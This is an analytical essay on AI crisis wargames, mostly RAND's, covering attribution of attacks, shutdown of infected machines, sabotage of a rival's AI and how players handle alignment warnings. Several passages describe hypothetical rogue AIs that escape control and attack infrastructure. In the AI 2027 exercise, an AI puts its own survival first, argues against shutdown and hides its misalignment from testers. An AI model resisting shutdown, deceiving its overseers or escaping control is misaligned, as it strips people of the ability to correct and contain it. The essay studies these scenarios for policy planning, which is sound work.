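RAND wanted one scenario to cover both an AI-enabled attack by a state and an AI acting alone, because a rogue AI would also have to work through computer networks, at least at first. Players face the attack before they know its source, and again once they do. The uncertainty about the source lasts one turn of a two-hour game, though in a real crisis the evidence might stay in dispute for months.

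In Robot Insurgency, the culprit is also always an AI and never China. Players probably suspected an AI early, because they had accepted an invitation to a "Day After AGI" exercise, and anyone who had heard the scenario's title would have known. If RAND sometimes made a state responsible, it could measure how often a committee blames an AI for something people did.

### Who played, and how notes became findings

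RAND ran the scenario four times over two months. Smith and colleagues give the make-up of each group:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
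| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places. They included former deputy secretaries, and the serving officials came from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. Intelligence Rising mostly lacked players like these. Some of the officials had attended the real meetings that the game imitates.

RAND didn't choose the officials at random, however. It started with offices that dealt with AI policy, then added agencies that AGI might affect, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people whom other guests recommended. The analysts were there because they already knew about AI and its security implications. A real committee might include several people who thought the idea of a rogue AI was silly, and they could take much longer to accept the news that opens the second turn.

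Smith and colleagues don't compare the third run, which had one official and eleven analysts, with the fourth, which had only officials, though that would be very interesting. They report how many exercises an event occurred in, but not which ones. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the groups didn't play exactly the same game.

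A dedicated notetaker recorded each discussion, including what players asked for and what their conversation implied they needed. RAND analysts who had watched the games then used the notes to identify the judgements that the players' decisions seemed to depend on. This is better than relying on a facilitator's memory years later, as the study of Intelligence Rising mostly did, but some of the needs identified are partly RAND's interpretation. For instance, players asked how to shut down only the riskiest machines, and RAND's analysts inferred a need to know which machines are in use across the country. That inference is fair, but the players may not have made it themselves.

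### China, terrorists or an AI

In every run, the players tried to work out who had attacked, because their preferred response depended on it:

- If China had done it, the players considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
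- If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

The players saw that these responses were mutually exclusive. The United States can't easily mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close technical cooperation.

Some invented numbers help to show what the committee was up against. Suppose it can either confront China or cooperate with it. If China is guilty, confronting it leads to 20 units of harm and cooperating leads to 60. If an AI is guilty, cooperating leads to 20 and confronting leads to 100, because the AI keeps spreading while the two countries prepare to fight. Let p be the probability that China did it. Confronting China is the better choice when

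20p + 100(1 − p) < 60p + 20(1 − p),

which works out to p greater than two-thirds. A committee that was 60% sure of China's guilt should still cooperate and expect 44 units of harm. If it knew the culprit for certain, it would expect only 20, so the answer is worth up to 24 units. But if every day of waiting adds 5 units, an investigation that takes five days costs more than it is worth.

The players reached a similar conclusion without doing the arithmetic. In all four runs, some of them wanted the government to invest in ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was guilty. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

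Fear of another attack had the opposite effect. Players said uncertainty about what might come next would make them favour more aggressive responses and more prevention, even if the prevention was itself disruptive. A committee with this fear may act before it has the evidence it considers essential. In the game, acting early has no bad consequences, because the second turn reveals the correct answer even if the players have just recommended a confrontation with China.

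Attribution was hard even in RAND games with a human culprit. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China secretly exploited American anger about AI before escalating to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage in time to respond. Adding a rogue AI to the list of suspects makes a mistake more harmful, because China would be an ally against the AI.

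### Which machines to switch off

Every group wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect critical infrastructure before the attack reached it, but doubted that the government could do this. The players didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. They wanted a much more specific list, with the most exposed systems first and instructions for taking each one offline.

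Private companies own most of the equipment, so the government would need their help at very short notice. Many of the robots may be imported, in which case it would need foreign manufacturers' help too. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, which makes sense because an attacker who controls a robot's software could ignore a command to stop. In two runs, the players worked backward to imagine how such switches might have come into use, and they raised concerns about security and civil rights. One security risk is that a hostile AI could do enormous damage with a network of remote off-switches.

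Players realised that emergency measures such as shutdowns would have serious economic and social effects, but they had no estimates of those effects. Disconnecting a city's power grid to protect it from an AI, for example, would leave the city without power. The Washington players in the AI 2027 exercise unplugged the world's servers and agreed afterwards that they had been too slow. RAND's players worried first about whether their government could carry out a controlled shutdown at all.

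### An opponent that doesn't answer

Once the players knew about the rogue AI, every group wanted to attack it but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. The larger options would destroy much of what the players were trying to protect. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far.

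Players had to guess at the AI's goals to choose a response, and said they needed to understand its motives and psychology better before anyone could communicate with it. They discussed capturing copies of the AI for study and wanted to know who had built it and whether it had been released by accident. Since most people who can do that kind of analysis work in private companies, some players suggested a standing arrangement with the AI labs. Others wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that operates mainly in computer networks, which no military has had to write before.

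RAND's scenario can't show whether talking to the AI would have helped, because its writers made the AI silent for every group. Players in the AI 2027 exercise can at least question whoever plays the AI.

The groups also planned to coordinate on a large scale with companies, other governments and civil society. Players in only one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they might have no safe way to reach any of them. Real officials would discover that within minutes, when their calls failed or an unexpected voice answered. A facilitator who adjudicated the players' plans could have confronted all four groups with this problem.

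The players disagreed most sharply about what role the public should play. In the two runs that discussed public messaging, some thought the threat might justify something like civil defence, with ordinary people destroying potentially dangerous machines. Others feared vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed to recover. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed the government would need a clear message whichever policy it chose.

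The groups agreed much more about China. All four considered international cooperation vital against a rogue AI and said it had to include China. They wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before a crisis, so that both governments would already be familiar with the danger. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of a distracted United States. These goals are hard to combine, because Beijing may see preparations meant to deter it as an American attempt to exploit the crisis. No one played the Chinese official who would have to judge the purpose of those preparations.

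### Did anyone want to stop building AI?

Smith and colleagues don't include a halt to American AI development among the responses, capabilities or playbooks they list. The closest measure is isolating data centres that may be compromised. In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI-enabled defences, and they wanted a plan to keep research and development going during an attack.

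This isn't strong evidence that the players rejected a halt. They were responding to an emergency, and cancelling the next model wouldn't have removed the agents already running factories. The players also didn't know whose AI it was, so it wasn't obvious which company to order to stop. A halt is a more natural response to a warning from inside a lab, before anything has escaped, and Robot Insurgency skips that stage.

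Still, relying on new AI for defence is risky in this crisis because, as in the Washington game, the defending AIs may be misaligned too. Smith and colleagues don't report anyone raising this risk.

Players did confront the drawbacks of slowing down in RAND's games about AI and the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* describes them as torn between adopting AI faster to keep up with China, which could worsen domestic unrest, and slowing down, which could lose economic and geopolitical ground. They were worried about jobs and social stability, so it is hard to tell how they would have weighed a danger that also threatened them personally.

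### The synthesis of 26 games

In 2026 RAND published a synthesis on loss of control that draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. The five scenarios were Remote Control; Cyber Surprise, a contest with China; Business and Civil Society; European Energy; and Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula. Robot Insurgency isn't among them. RAND describes their common subject broadly, as a period in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. The players again said which issues, capabilities and playbooks they thought mattered most.

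If players facing an energy crisis in Europe ask for the same thing as players facing one in Korea, the request is less likely to be a product of one script. But 26 games over five scenarios average about five each, hardly more than the four runs of Robot Insurgency. A loss of technical control is also a different problem from a loss of public trust, and we can't tell from the total of 26 how many committees had to deal with an AI acting alone.

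RAND's totals can't be added either. The economic synthesis also covers 26 games, from April 2025 to May 2026, and it includes Business and Civil Society games as well. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games played in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026, and some of those may be the European Energy games in the loss-of-control synthesis. Adding the three gives 69, which probably counts many games twice. Because of this overlap, a recommendation that appears in two of these publications may come from a single game.

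Smith and colleagues call their account of Robot Insurgency an initial view and say that its list of capabilities isn't exhaustive. They plan to look for patterns across different scenarios, as the later syntheses do. They would judge which policies are best only after enough runs of a single scenario, and four is presumably too few.

They also propose a better test of the players' wishes. In a future version of Robot Insurgency, players might be able to trace the attack quickly, start with better-protected infrastructure, or look for faults in a finished playbook. This would bring the games closer to Bartels's alternative-conditions type, and players who were wrong about what was missing would face the consequences in the game. For example, every group thought fast attribution was essential. If groups that learn the culprit on the first day still can't stop the AI, money for attribution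 might be better spent on off-switches and backup systems.

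## RAND's games about a rival state that may be ahead

The main danger in Robot Insurgency is an AI that nobody controls. In some of RAND's other games, such an AI is only one possibility, and the players worry more about another country getting ahead. A government that thinks it is losing a race has a strong reason to overlook faults in its own AI, and it may want to attack its rival's AI.

### How Cyber Surprise unfolds

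RAND ran Cyber Surprise six times in 2025, using the Day After method, in which players act as the Principals Committee and advise the president. The players were RAND analysts and outside experts, and some sessions included former senior national security officials. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report on the game, describes the scenario.

American intelligence learns that China has an advanced cyber AI system, LING MAO, which can analyse and write code and repair the software flaws that let intruders in. Around the same time, American spies start losing access to Chinese networks they have been able to enter for years, because the flaws they relied on are disappearing at unprecedented speed.

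The crisis gets worse over the next week as cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a major typhoon, which threatens its chip production and communications. The evidence points toward Beijing but is not conclusive.

In the first part of this scenario, China fixes its own software, and the Americans lose access they had used for espionage. None of this is an attack, but a country with well-defended networks has less to fear from retaliation, so it can attack others more freely. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe, and the rival reacts.

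The scenario then includes real attacks, which will seem to confirm the fears of anyone who already expected the worst. A version in which the week passes without attacks would show how many players still want to strike.

### Sabotage, remaining access and theft

Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures. Some wanted to sabotage LING MAO, and others wanted to exploit whatever access to Chinese networks remained. A few raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to acquire the model itself. (The newsletter calls this the "Firefox Gambit", presumably after the film in which an American pilot steals a Soviet fighter plane.)

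Sabotage could slow China down, but the Americans wouldn't learn much from it about what China had built. Theft could close the gap without destroying anything, and China might not notice for a while. In the AI 2027 exercise, China has already stolen from an American company when play begins.

Stealing LING MAO also carries a risk. One explanation for the attacks is that its operators can't control it. If so, an American agency that copied it would have a system that even its developers couldn't restrain, and would be under pressure to use it quickly. The newsletter doesn't mention any player raising this risk.

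### Use it or lose it

Several players saw the decision in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms. The same reasoning appears in nuclear strategy, where a state that expects to lose its missiles in an attack may be tempted to fire them first. In Cyber Surprise, the Americans can interfere with LING MAO only while they still have access, which LING MAO is closing off. If they wait, they may have to accept whatever advantage it gives China.

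A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the disappearing access matters. Suppose there is an even chance that LING MAO will give China a lasting advantage, which would cost the United States 100 units. Sabotage prevents the loss half the time, and Chinese retaliation costs 20 whether or not the sabotage works. Striking now is then worth

0.5 × 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 5.

If the access were going to last, the committee could first find out whether the advantage was real and strike only if it was. That would be worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 100 − 20) = 15, so the committee should wait. If the access will be gone by the time the answer arrives, waiting is worth nothing and striking is the better choice, even though China's intentions are the same.

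The result also depends on China's lead being permanent. If the lead would last only until American companies caught up, the loss might be 30 instead of 100. Sabotage would then prevent a loss of 15 on average, even if the committee was certain that the lead was real, and retaliation would still cause a loss of 20. The newsletter reports that players feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, not just a temporary setback, and that this fear could justify risking retaliation.

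The players knew little about the size of the lead or how long it would last. They lacked reliable intelligence about LING MAO and about how far comparable American models had progressed. Even a committee of cabinet members might not know what American companies had built, because those companies do most of the work and control most of the information about it.

That second gap should be much easier to close. In its economic games, RAND recommended that governments build the capacity to evaluate frontier AI systems without relying on the labs' own reports. This would help in Cyber Surprise too. If an American lab had a system as good as LING MAO, the government could use it to fix American networks and would have less reason to attack China's.

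### Three possible culprits

The players never settled who was responsible for the attacks, which could have come from the Chinese state, an AI that had escaped its operators' control, or someone else exploiting the confusion.

Sabotaging LING MAO makes the most sense if the Chinese state is responsible. If the AI is out of control, Beijing might want help stopping it, but an unannounced American attack could disrupt Chinese engineers as they try to regain control. If a third party is responsible, the United States could end up fighting China over something China didn't do.

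The Robot Insurgency players faced a similar list of suspects and looked for measures that would make sense whoever was guilty. The Cyber Surprise players also wanted to protect critical infrastructure, but many were ready to act against China before they knew who was responsible. One likely reason is that the briefing introduces a powerful Chinese AI before any attack, so China is the obvious suspect. Another is that players who delay in Cyber Surprise lose the means to strike back, as well as facing more attacks.

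In Cyber Surprise, a misaligned AI is only one possible explanation for the attacks. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* includes the game for its lessons about losing control of AI. In the newsletter's account, players don't receive a failed safety test or a warning from an engineer. They have to weigh the possibility of an uncontrolled AI against that of a hostile government, which is a much more familiar enemy.

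The newsletter concludes that defence planners may need to worry first about AI that automates conflict faster than rivals can respond, "rather than distant visions of superintelligence". Its own account suggests that the two concerns are not entirely separate. An AI could escape its operators and attack banks without being superintelligent, and confusion about who was responsible could start a war.

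Players repeatedly asked for playbooks prepared before such a crisis, covering infrastructure protection, economic disruption and coordination with allies. After its Societal Warfare games, in which China secretly exploits American unrest, RAND found that conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough, and recommended clear escalation strategies. A playbook for Cyber Surprise would also need an escalation strategy, because players with no planned options between doing nothing and sabotaging a Chinese AI may choose sabotage.

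### What counts as a lead in Two Moonshots

The players' fear of falling behind is easier to examine in Two Moonshots, because RAND connected it to a belief they held about AGI. According to Girven, the game begins with China announcing a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims that it already has AGI and asks Washington for immediate support.

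Neither announcement proves much, because China has only announced a goal and the American company has a financial interest in being believed. It is unclear who is ahead, or whether either side has anything that qualifies as AGI. Themes that emerged over six runs of the game included the need for credible technical verification, ways to work with AI companies, and the ability to act quickly.

Predd and colleagues found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage over everyone else wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

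Someone who defines AGI as a very good office worker might see a Chinese success as a commercial problem that could take years to develop. Someone who defines it as a machine that can quickly design better machines might think the contest will be over within months. The two could hear the same briefing and disagree about whether there is time to meet with Congress, without noticing that they mean different things by AGI.

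This is better evidence about what caused the aggression than Cyber Surprise provides, because the players who disagreed were responding to the same news. But it doesn't prove that belief in a first-mover advantage caused it. People who already favour a hard line toward China may find it easier to believe that the first country to build AGI will win.

The usual procedures also matter for misalignment. A committee that skips legal review and consultation to save time will probably be tempted to skip safety testing, which also takes time and can give unwelcome results. In Two Moonshots, the government must decide whether to support a company that says it has AGI. It should arguably ask first whether the system is safe, but a group mainly worried about China may ask only whether it works.

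### Tsunami and the years after a breakthrough

A Day After game concentrates on one crisis. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) introduces a broader game about how the development and deployment of AGI might change relations between states. The game explores the decisions national leaders must make as they develop AGI and integrate it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural challenges.

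If integration counts, the country with the most capable AI may not be ahead, because its companies may be slow to reorganise, its army may not trust the system or its voters may resist it. Suppose one country's AI has a capability of 100 and reaches 20% of its economy, while a rival's AI has a capability of 70 and reaches 60%. If the benefit is capability multiplied by the share of the economy reached, the country with the better AI gets 20 and its rival gets 42.

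A leader who is behind in research could therefore respond by adopting AI faster, which is less dangerous than sabotage but has its own risks. Players in RAND's economic games feared unrest at home and worried that a few AI companies might become as powerful as governments. They also feared that tax revenue would shrink as workers lost their jobs, just as demand for public spending rose. A government in that position might find it harder to pay for its army, even if it had the best AI.

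Adoption can also hide a misaligned system and make it harder to switch off. If an AI does useful work in thousands of companies and in the armed forces, switching it off after a warning is much more disruptive than it would be in the laboratory. A leader who adopts AI quickly to keep up with a rival therefore gives up some of the ability to reverse that decision.

RAND doesn't name misalignment among the pressures when it introduces Tsunami. It defines AGI by capability, as extremely capable AI that matches humans in most or all domains, which leaves open whether the system's goals match what its developers intended. RAND emphasizes what states do with AGI. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, the players all know that a state that builds the most advanced AI first can still destroy the world with it.

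RAND says the paper offers lessons about designing such games as well as about how nations might behave. The two are hard to separate because someone has to decide, by rule or case by case, how quickly AGI produces economic or military strength. Players have a strong reason to race if that strength arrives immediately, but a rival's breakthrough is less alarming if it takes ten years of building factories and retraining people. A finding that leaders race in such a game would partly reflect that assumption, so it makes sense for the designers to discuss both kinds of lesson together. They present the work as a way to begin to understand AGI's effects on geopolitics.

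### When the rival can answer

As in Robot Insurgency, nobody plays China in Cyber Surprise. This probably makes aggressive advice easier to give. It also removes a source of reassurance, since a Chinese official could have offered to share information about the attacks or admitted that LING MAO was out of control. (The official might have been lying, of course, and the players would have had to judge that too.)

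*Red Kraken*, a Taiwan crisis exercise from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, shows what a responsive opponent can add to a game. An AI agent plays the attacker and adapts to what the American side does. By the third move, the Americans were defending a wide range of systems, so the agent attacked something they had left undefended, the AI software used to forecast demand, schedule cargo and decide where to send scarce transport.

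The agent had moved from disrupting systems directly to corrupting the information that people used to make decisions. It targeted training data, the permissions that let software act, and the steps where humans give approval. CSIS observed that every defensive choice revealed the Americans' priorities and showed the attacker where they were weak. A script written in advance, like RAND's, can't exploit a particular group's mistakes this way.

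In Intelligence Rising, other people play China and can retaliate, but the side that was falling behind still attacked the leader in quite a few games. Axios reported that the designers had grown more concerned about this over time. So the lack of a Chinese player is probably not the only reason for the aggression in Cyber Surprise. However, Intelligence Rising also rewards players for winning, which real officials might care about less.

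Root reaches a similarly pessimistic starting point with mathematics and no human players. In the simplest version of his model, the United States and China each choose once. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other. The structure is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and some invented payoffs show how it works, with the American result first in each pair:

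| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better either way, and the same is true for China, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

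Root then adds complications, including repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Repetition matters because a country that sabotages today can expect sabotage in return. If each round has a 50% chance of being followed by another, and one act of sabotage ends cooperation for good, then with the payoffs above, continued cooperation is worth 3 / (1 − 0.5) = 6 on average. Sabotaging first yields 4 now and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5, so cooperation is better.

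If the chance of another round falls to 20%, cooperation is worth 3.75 and sabotage 4.25. A government that believes AGI will settle the contest is in roughly this position, because it doesn't expect another round in which it could be punished. That belief can make sabotage attractive even to a government that would otherwise have kept a bargain.

Misalignment can instead favor cooperation. Suppose that any sabotage makes both countries rush and neglect safety, which lowers each one's payoff by 2. In a single round, a country whose rival cooperates now gets 3 from cooperating and only 2 from sabotage. If the rival sabotages, it gets −2 from cooperating and −1 from sabotage, so a country that expects sabotage will still choose it. A shared danger makes cooperation possible in this example, but each side has to believe that the danger is real and that the other side will cooperate. The Cyber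 Surprise players had no Chinese counterpart who could convince them that China would cooperate.

RAND has since started playing another game, Breakwater, that addresses the question more directly. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, either to secure their own lead or to stop the rival from reaching AGI first. It also examines how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the players' willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

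RAND calls its results so far initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. To isolate the effect of beliefs about how soon AGI will arrive, it could brief some groups that AGI is a year away and others that it is ten years away, keeping everything else the same. That would avoid the main problem with the evidence from Two Moonshots, where players brought their own beliefs about this.

### Making a rival's lead less frightening

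In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), propose a way to reduce the pressure to strike first. They warn that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race, which endangers the United States itself. Their proposal draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The best-known example is the missile submarine, which could survive a surprise attack and so made firing first less urgent.

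For AI, they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. In the Cyber Surprise calculation above, this would reduce the 100 units the United States stood to lose. If the loss fell below 40, sabotage that worked half the time wouldn't be worth 20 units of retaliation, even if China's advantage was certain. The committee could accept losing the access and keep investigating.

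This resilience would be hard to achieve because the government would have to build it before the crisis, while many officials still doubted they would need it. It would also have to work against AI capabilities nobody has seen yet. If an AI can find and exploit weaknesses faster than people can repair them, a network that looks resilient today may not stay that way for long.

Frelinger and Mueller say explicitly that their strategy is not meant to win the race or limit the pace of progress. This should make it easier to accept in Washington than a pause, and the United States could start without China's agreement. But it does little about a misaligned AI inside an American company. Better-protected networks might limit the damage if such a system escaped, but the company could keep building more capable versions at the same speed. The strategy would help mainly by giving officials more time,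 and they would still have to decide to use some of it to check their own systems.

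## What recurs across the games, and how players treat alignment warnings

Officials who gain time in an AI race still have to decide to use it to check their own AI. Most of the games gave players some version of that choice, but the designers had settled much in advance. A pattern across the games may therefore come from the rules or the scenario rather than from the players' decisions.

Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* uses the mechanics of the AI 2027 exercise with very different players. An organisation concerned with animal welfare ran the exercise once unchanged, then rewrote it around farming. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played the latest version in Warsaw. Over four rounds and three hours, they acted as governments, AI labs, meat companies, charities, funders and the media. The scenario began in January 2029, as China introduced an AI-run system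 for raising caged chickens.

In the table below, "common" means most or all runs and "occasional" means some of them. "Given" means the scenario supplied the pattern before the players chose anything. For Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise, the entries refer to what players recommended, which nobody carried out.

| Pattern | Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 exercise and variants | Animal welfare version | Robot Insurgency | Cyber Surprise |
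|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for more capable AI | Common | Common, given | Common, given | Not reported | Common, given |
| Espionage | Common | Common, given | Not reported | Not reported | Occasional |
| Blocs | Common | Not reported | Occasional | Not reported | Not reported |
| Escalation between states | Occasional | Common | Common | Occasional, if players blamed China | Common |
| Agreements | Occasional | Occasional | Occasional | Common, as a wish | Not reported |
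| Pausing AI development | Occasional early, absent at deployment | Occasional | Occasional, short-lived | Not reported | Not reported |
| Safety spending | Common, but late | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Many entries are "not reported", partly because the organisers published little and partly because some games gave players no way to take the action concerned.

### What the players did and what the rules did

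When a game's scenario guarantees a pattern, seeing that pattern is no evidence that people are inclined to produce it. Suppose a pattern turns up in 80% of games if people are inclined to produce it and in 30% if they aren't. Seeing it once then favours the inclination by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. Seeing it in two unrelated designs favours it by about 7 to 1, enough to move someone from even odds to 88%. But if the scenario guarantees the pattern, both percentages are 100, so the ratio stays at 1 however many games are played.

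Racing does badly on this test because it is partly built into the games. Intelligence Rising gives victory to teams that get ahead, the AI 2027 exercise fixes the pace of progress in advance, and Cyber Surprise opens with news of a Chinese lead. The animal welfare version provides the most interesting evidence because its players had come to talk about chickens and pigs. The organisers said that next time they would require more of the players' actions to be about animals rather than the AI race. So the race drew in people with no special interest in it, although their scenario already had the labs speeding up and mentioned China on its first page.

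Espionage is a better-supported pattern in players' choices. The AI 2027 exercise isn't evidence for it, because the game begins with stolen model weights. In Intelligence Rising, the rules allow theft without requiring it, and players chose it constantly. But those rules also encourage secrecy, as do the rules of *agi development role playing game*, which give every group secret goals and one private action per round. Players with a secret goal and a private line to the game master will probably use both. Cyber Surprise has no score or private actions, yet a few players still suggested stealing the Chinese model. They were playing people whose spies were already inside Chinese networks, which made the idea easier to think of.

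Escalation is the best supported of the seven patterns. The rules of Intelligence Rising actually penalise war, but the trailing side still attacked in quite a few games. Cyber Surprise offers no victory, and many players wanted sabotage anyway. Every run of the animal welfare game ended with the United States and China heading toward a major war. (That last result isn't fully independent, since Sentient Futures had help from the AI Futures Project.)

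Robot Insurgency complicates this. Its players were ready to treat the attack as an act of war if China was responsible, but wanted to work with China immediately if an AI was. The briefing encouraged some of this. In Smith and colleagues' summary of the scenario, the government is already considering military options against states and a shutdown of digital systems before the players speak. The summary doesn't mention a private channel to Beijing, so that idea more probably came from the players. If so, players in these games escalate against a rival state they think is gaining on them, rather than against whatever frightens them.

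Agreements were rare and usually fell apart. In Intelligence Rising, at least one party usually cheated, though the game's optional defection check may have prompted some of the cheating. Players in Warsaw also made a pause agreement that collapsed, and their organisers don't mention any rule that prompts signatories to cheat. The clear exception is the Plan A game, where a pause held. This is limited evidence from games with different designs, but it fits the earlier finding that the leading country's attitude matters most.

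The finding that companies left safety late comes only from Intelligence Rising, and its rules require teams to use a lot of their resources for early safety work. The finding that most games ended with two blocs also comes mainly from this game, although its rules let players keep four separate teams.

### What heeding a warning costs, and who pays

An alignment warning, meaning any sign that an AI may be misaligned or unsafe to deploy, takes a different form in each family of games. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator explicitly offers a team with RTAI in reach the option to delay because of safety concerns. In the AI 2027 exercise, the warning is suspicious conduct by the person playing the AI. In RAND's games, it is initially ambiguous evidence in a crisis briefing.

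A team that accepts the offer in Intelligence Rising gives up two game years and probably its chance of winning. It bears that loss alone, while the other teams share the benefit of a safer world. They can compensate it only through an agreement made earlier.

In the AI 2027 exercise, a delay shortens the leading company's lead by some months, and its government loses whatever that lead was worth. The AI also loses from a delay. The AI that Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* put its own survival first, so a shutdown would have meant failure for it. The player with the most to lose from a shutdown can therefore argue against it, and may know the technical facts better than anyone else in the room. No other game in the comparison has this feature, which seems realistic.

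The shutdowns that the Robot Insurgency players recommended, by contrast, hurt only cities and companies outside the room and never limited the players' next decision.

In RAND's European sessions, officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played ministers whose own government had funded the developer of FlowGPT. RAND found that acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting political and economic damage, because the company was a strategic asset. The danger in that scenario was misuse, but a cabinet that had praised a misaligned model would be just as embarrassed. Designers of race games tend to leave these consequences out, perhaps because they are hard to score, although officials probably feel them more keenly than a small shift in the balance of power.

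### How clear the warning is, and whether anyone can check it

Players of Intelligence Rising learn little from the offer except that a risk exists, and they have nothing to investigate before the roll. A team that waits therefore never discovers that its system was fine all along, which is one of the main things a real developer would hope to learn from a delay.

In the AI 2027 exercise, players can find out whether the AI is misaligned, although a misaligned AI will try to hide it. Waiting for better evidence is risky because the AI grows more capable every round, and a test that people can understand in the first round may be beyond them by the fourth. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, players eventually received an unmistakable warning but judged that it was too late to act on it.

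In Robot Insurgency, the script settles the question after one turn, so the players never check for themselves. Their discussions show what they would like to check, but not whether they would wait for the result if a rival were acting in the meantime.

Ministers in the European games had no trustworthy way to evaluate FlowGPT. Their only detailed information about the warning came from its developer, so they relied on risk assessments that the company provided voluntarily and might have slanted. They also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem. Afterwards, they wanted their own technical staff and thresholds agreed in advance for when an incident becomes a crisis. RAND also noted that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to demand more information.

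In the animal welfare game, players representing animal rights groups organised a strike by vegan employees at a large AI company, which worked briefly. Once US labs had AGI, the employees became replaceable and the American government ordered the company to fire them. Their complaint was about farming, not misalignment, but many real alignment warnings would presumably also come from staff, who would be easiest to ignore at about the time their warnings mattered most.

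Across the games, players acted on warnings more readily when the warnings were clear and they had little to lose by acting. No team in Intelligence Rising waited when the warning was vague and delay could lose it the game. The Washington players shut down every server after an open rebellion. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to attack or contain the AI once they were certain, and they gave up nothing by advising it. This pattern makes sense, but it can't show what caused the players to act, because the clearest warnings also came from different games, with different players and no rival about to finish.

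### Why players might ignore a warning

A player may believe an alignment warning and still go ahead because waiting lets somebody else win the race, or because a rival will run the same risk anyway. The early pauses in Intelligence Rising fit this explanation, as does the Chinese team that spent years on testing after it had won.

**Doubt about the evidence.** Players won't act on a warning that doesn't change their beliefs. The shift between the two turns of Robot Insurgency fits this explanation, because players who had disagreed about who was responsible agreed on cooperation with China once they knew the culprit. Players can also doubt how much a problem matters, even if they accept that it is real. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* complains that many people now treat an AI that lies or cheats 1% of the time as pretty good, and a player with that attitude could believe a warning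 without acting on it.

Doubt is unlikely to explain everything in Intelligence Rising. Teams reached RTAI with different amounts of safety research, so their odds at the safety check must have varied, yet none of them waited. If the size of the danger had been deciding the matter, at least one team with poor odds should have stopped. (The facilitators may not have told the teams their odds, which would weaken the argument.)

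Players may decide against waiting because they want to finish the game, and waiting is a dull way to end a long afternoon. This explanation fits the last turn of Intelligence Rising well, but it applies less to RAND's games, which have two turns and end on time whatever the committee recommends.

Players may ignore warnings because they think real executives and presidents would, even when they themselves would have stopped. Sentient Futures acknowledges that its game was only as good as the players' ability to model their characters' perspectives. A player who expects leaders to be reckless has to act recklessly to portray them accurately.

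These explanations can all produce identical behaviour, as a rough model of one team's choice shows. Let m be the team's belief that its system is misaligned. Deploying gains W if the system is safe and loses L if it isn't. If the team waits, it learns how to make its system safe, but it keeps only a chance q of still getting there first. Leaving aside the danger from the rival's own system, the team deploys when

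(1 − m) × W − m × L > q × W,

which is the same as m < (1 − q) × W / (W + L).

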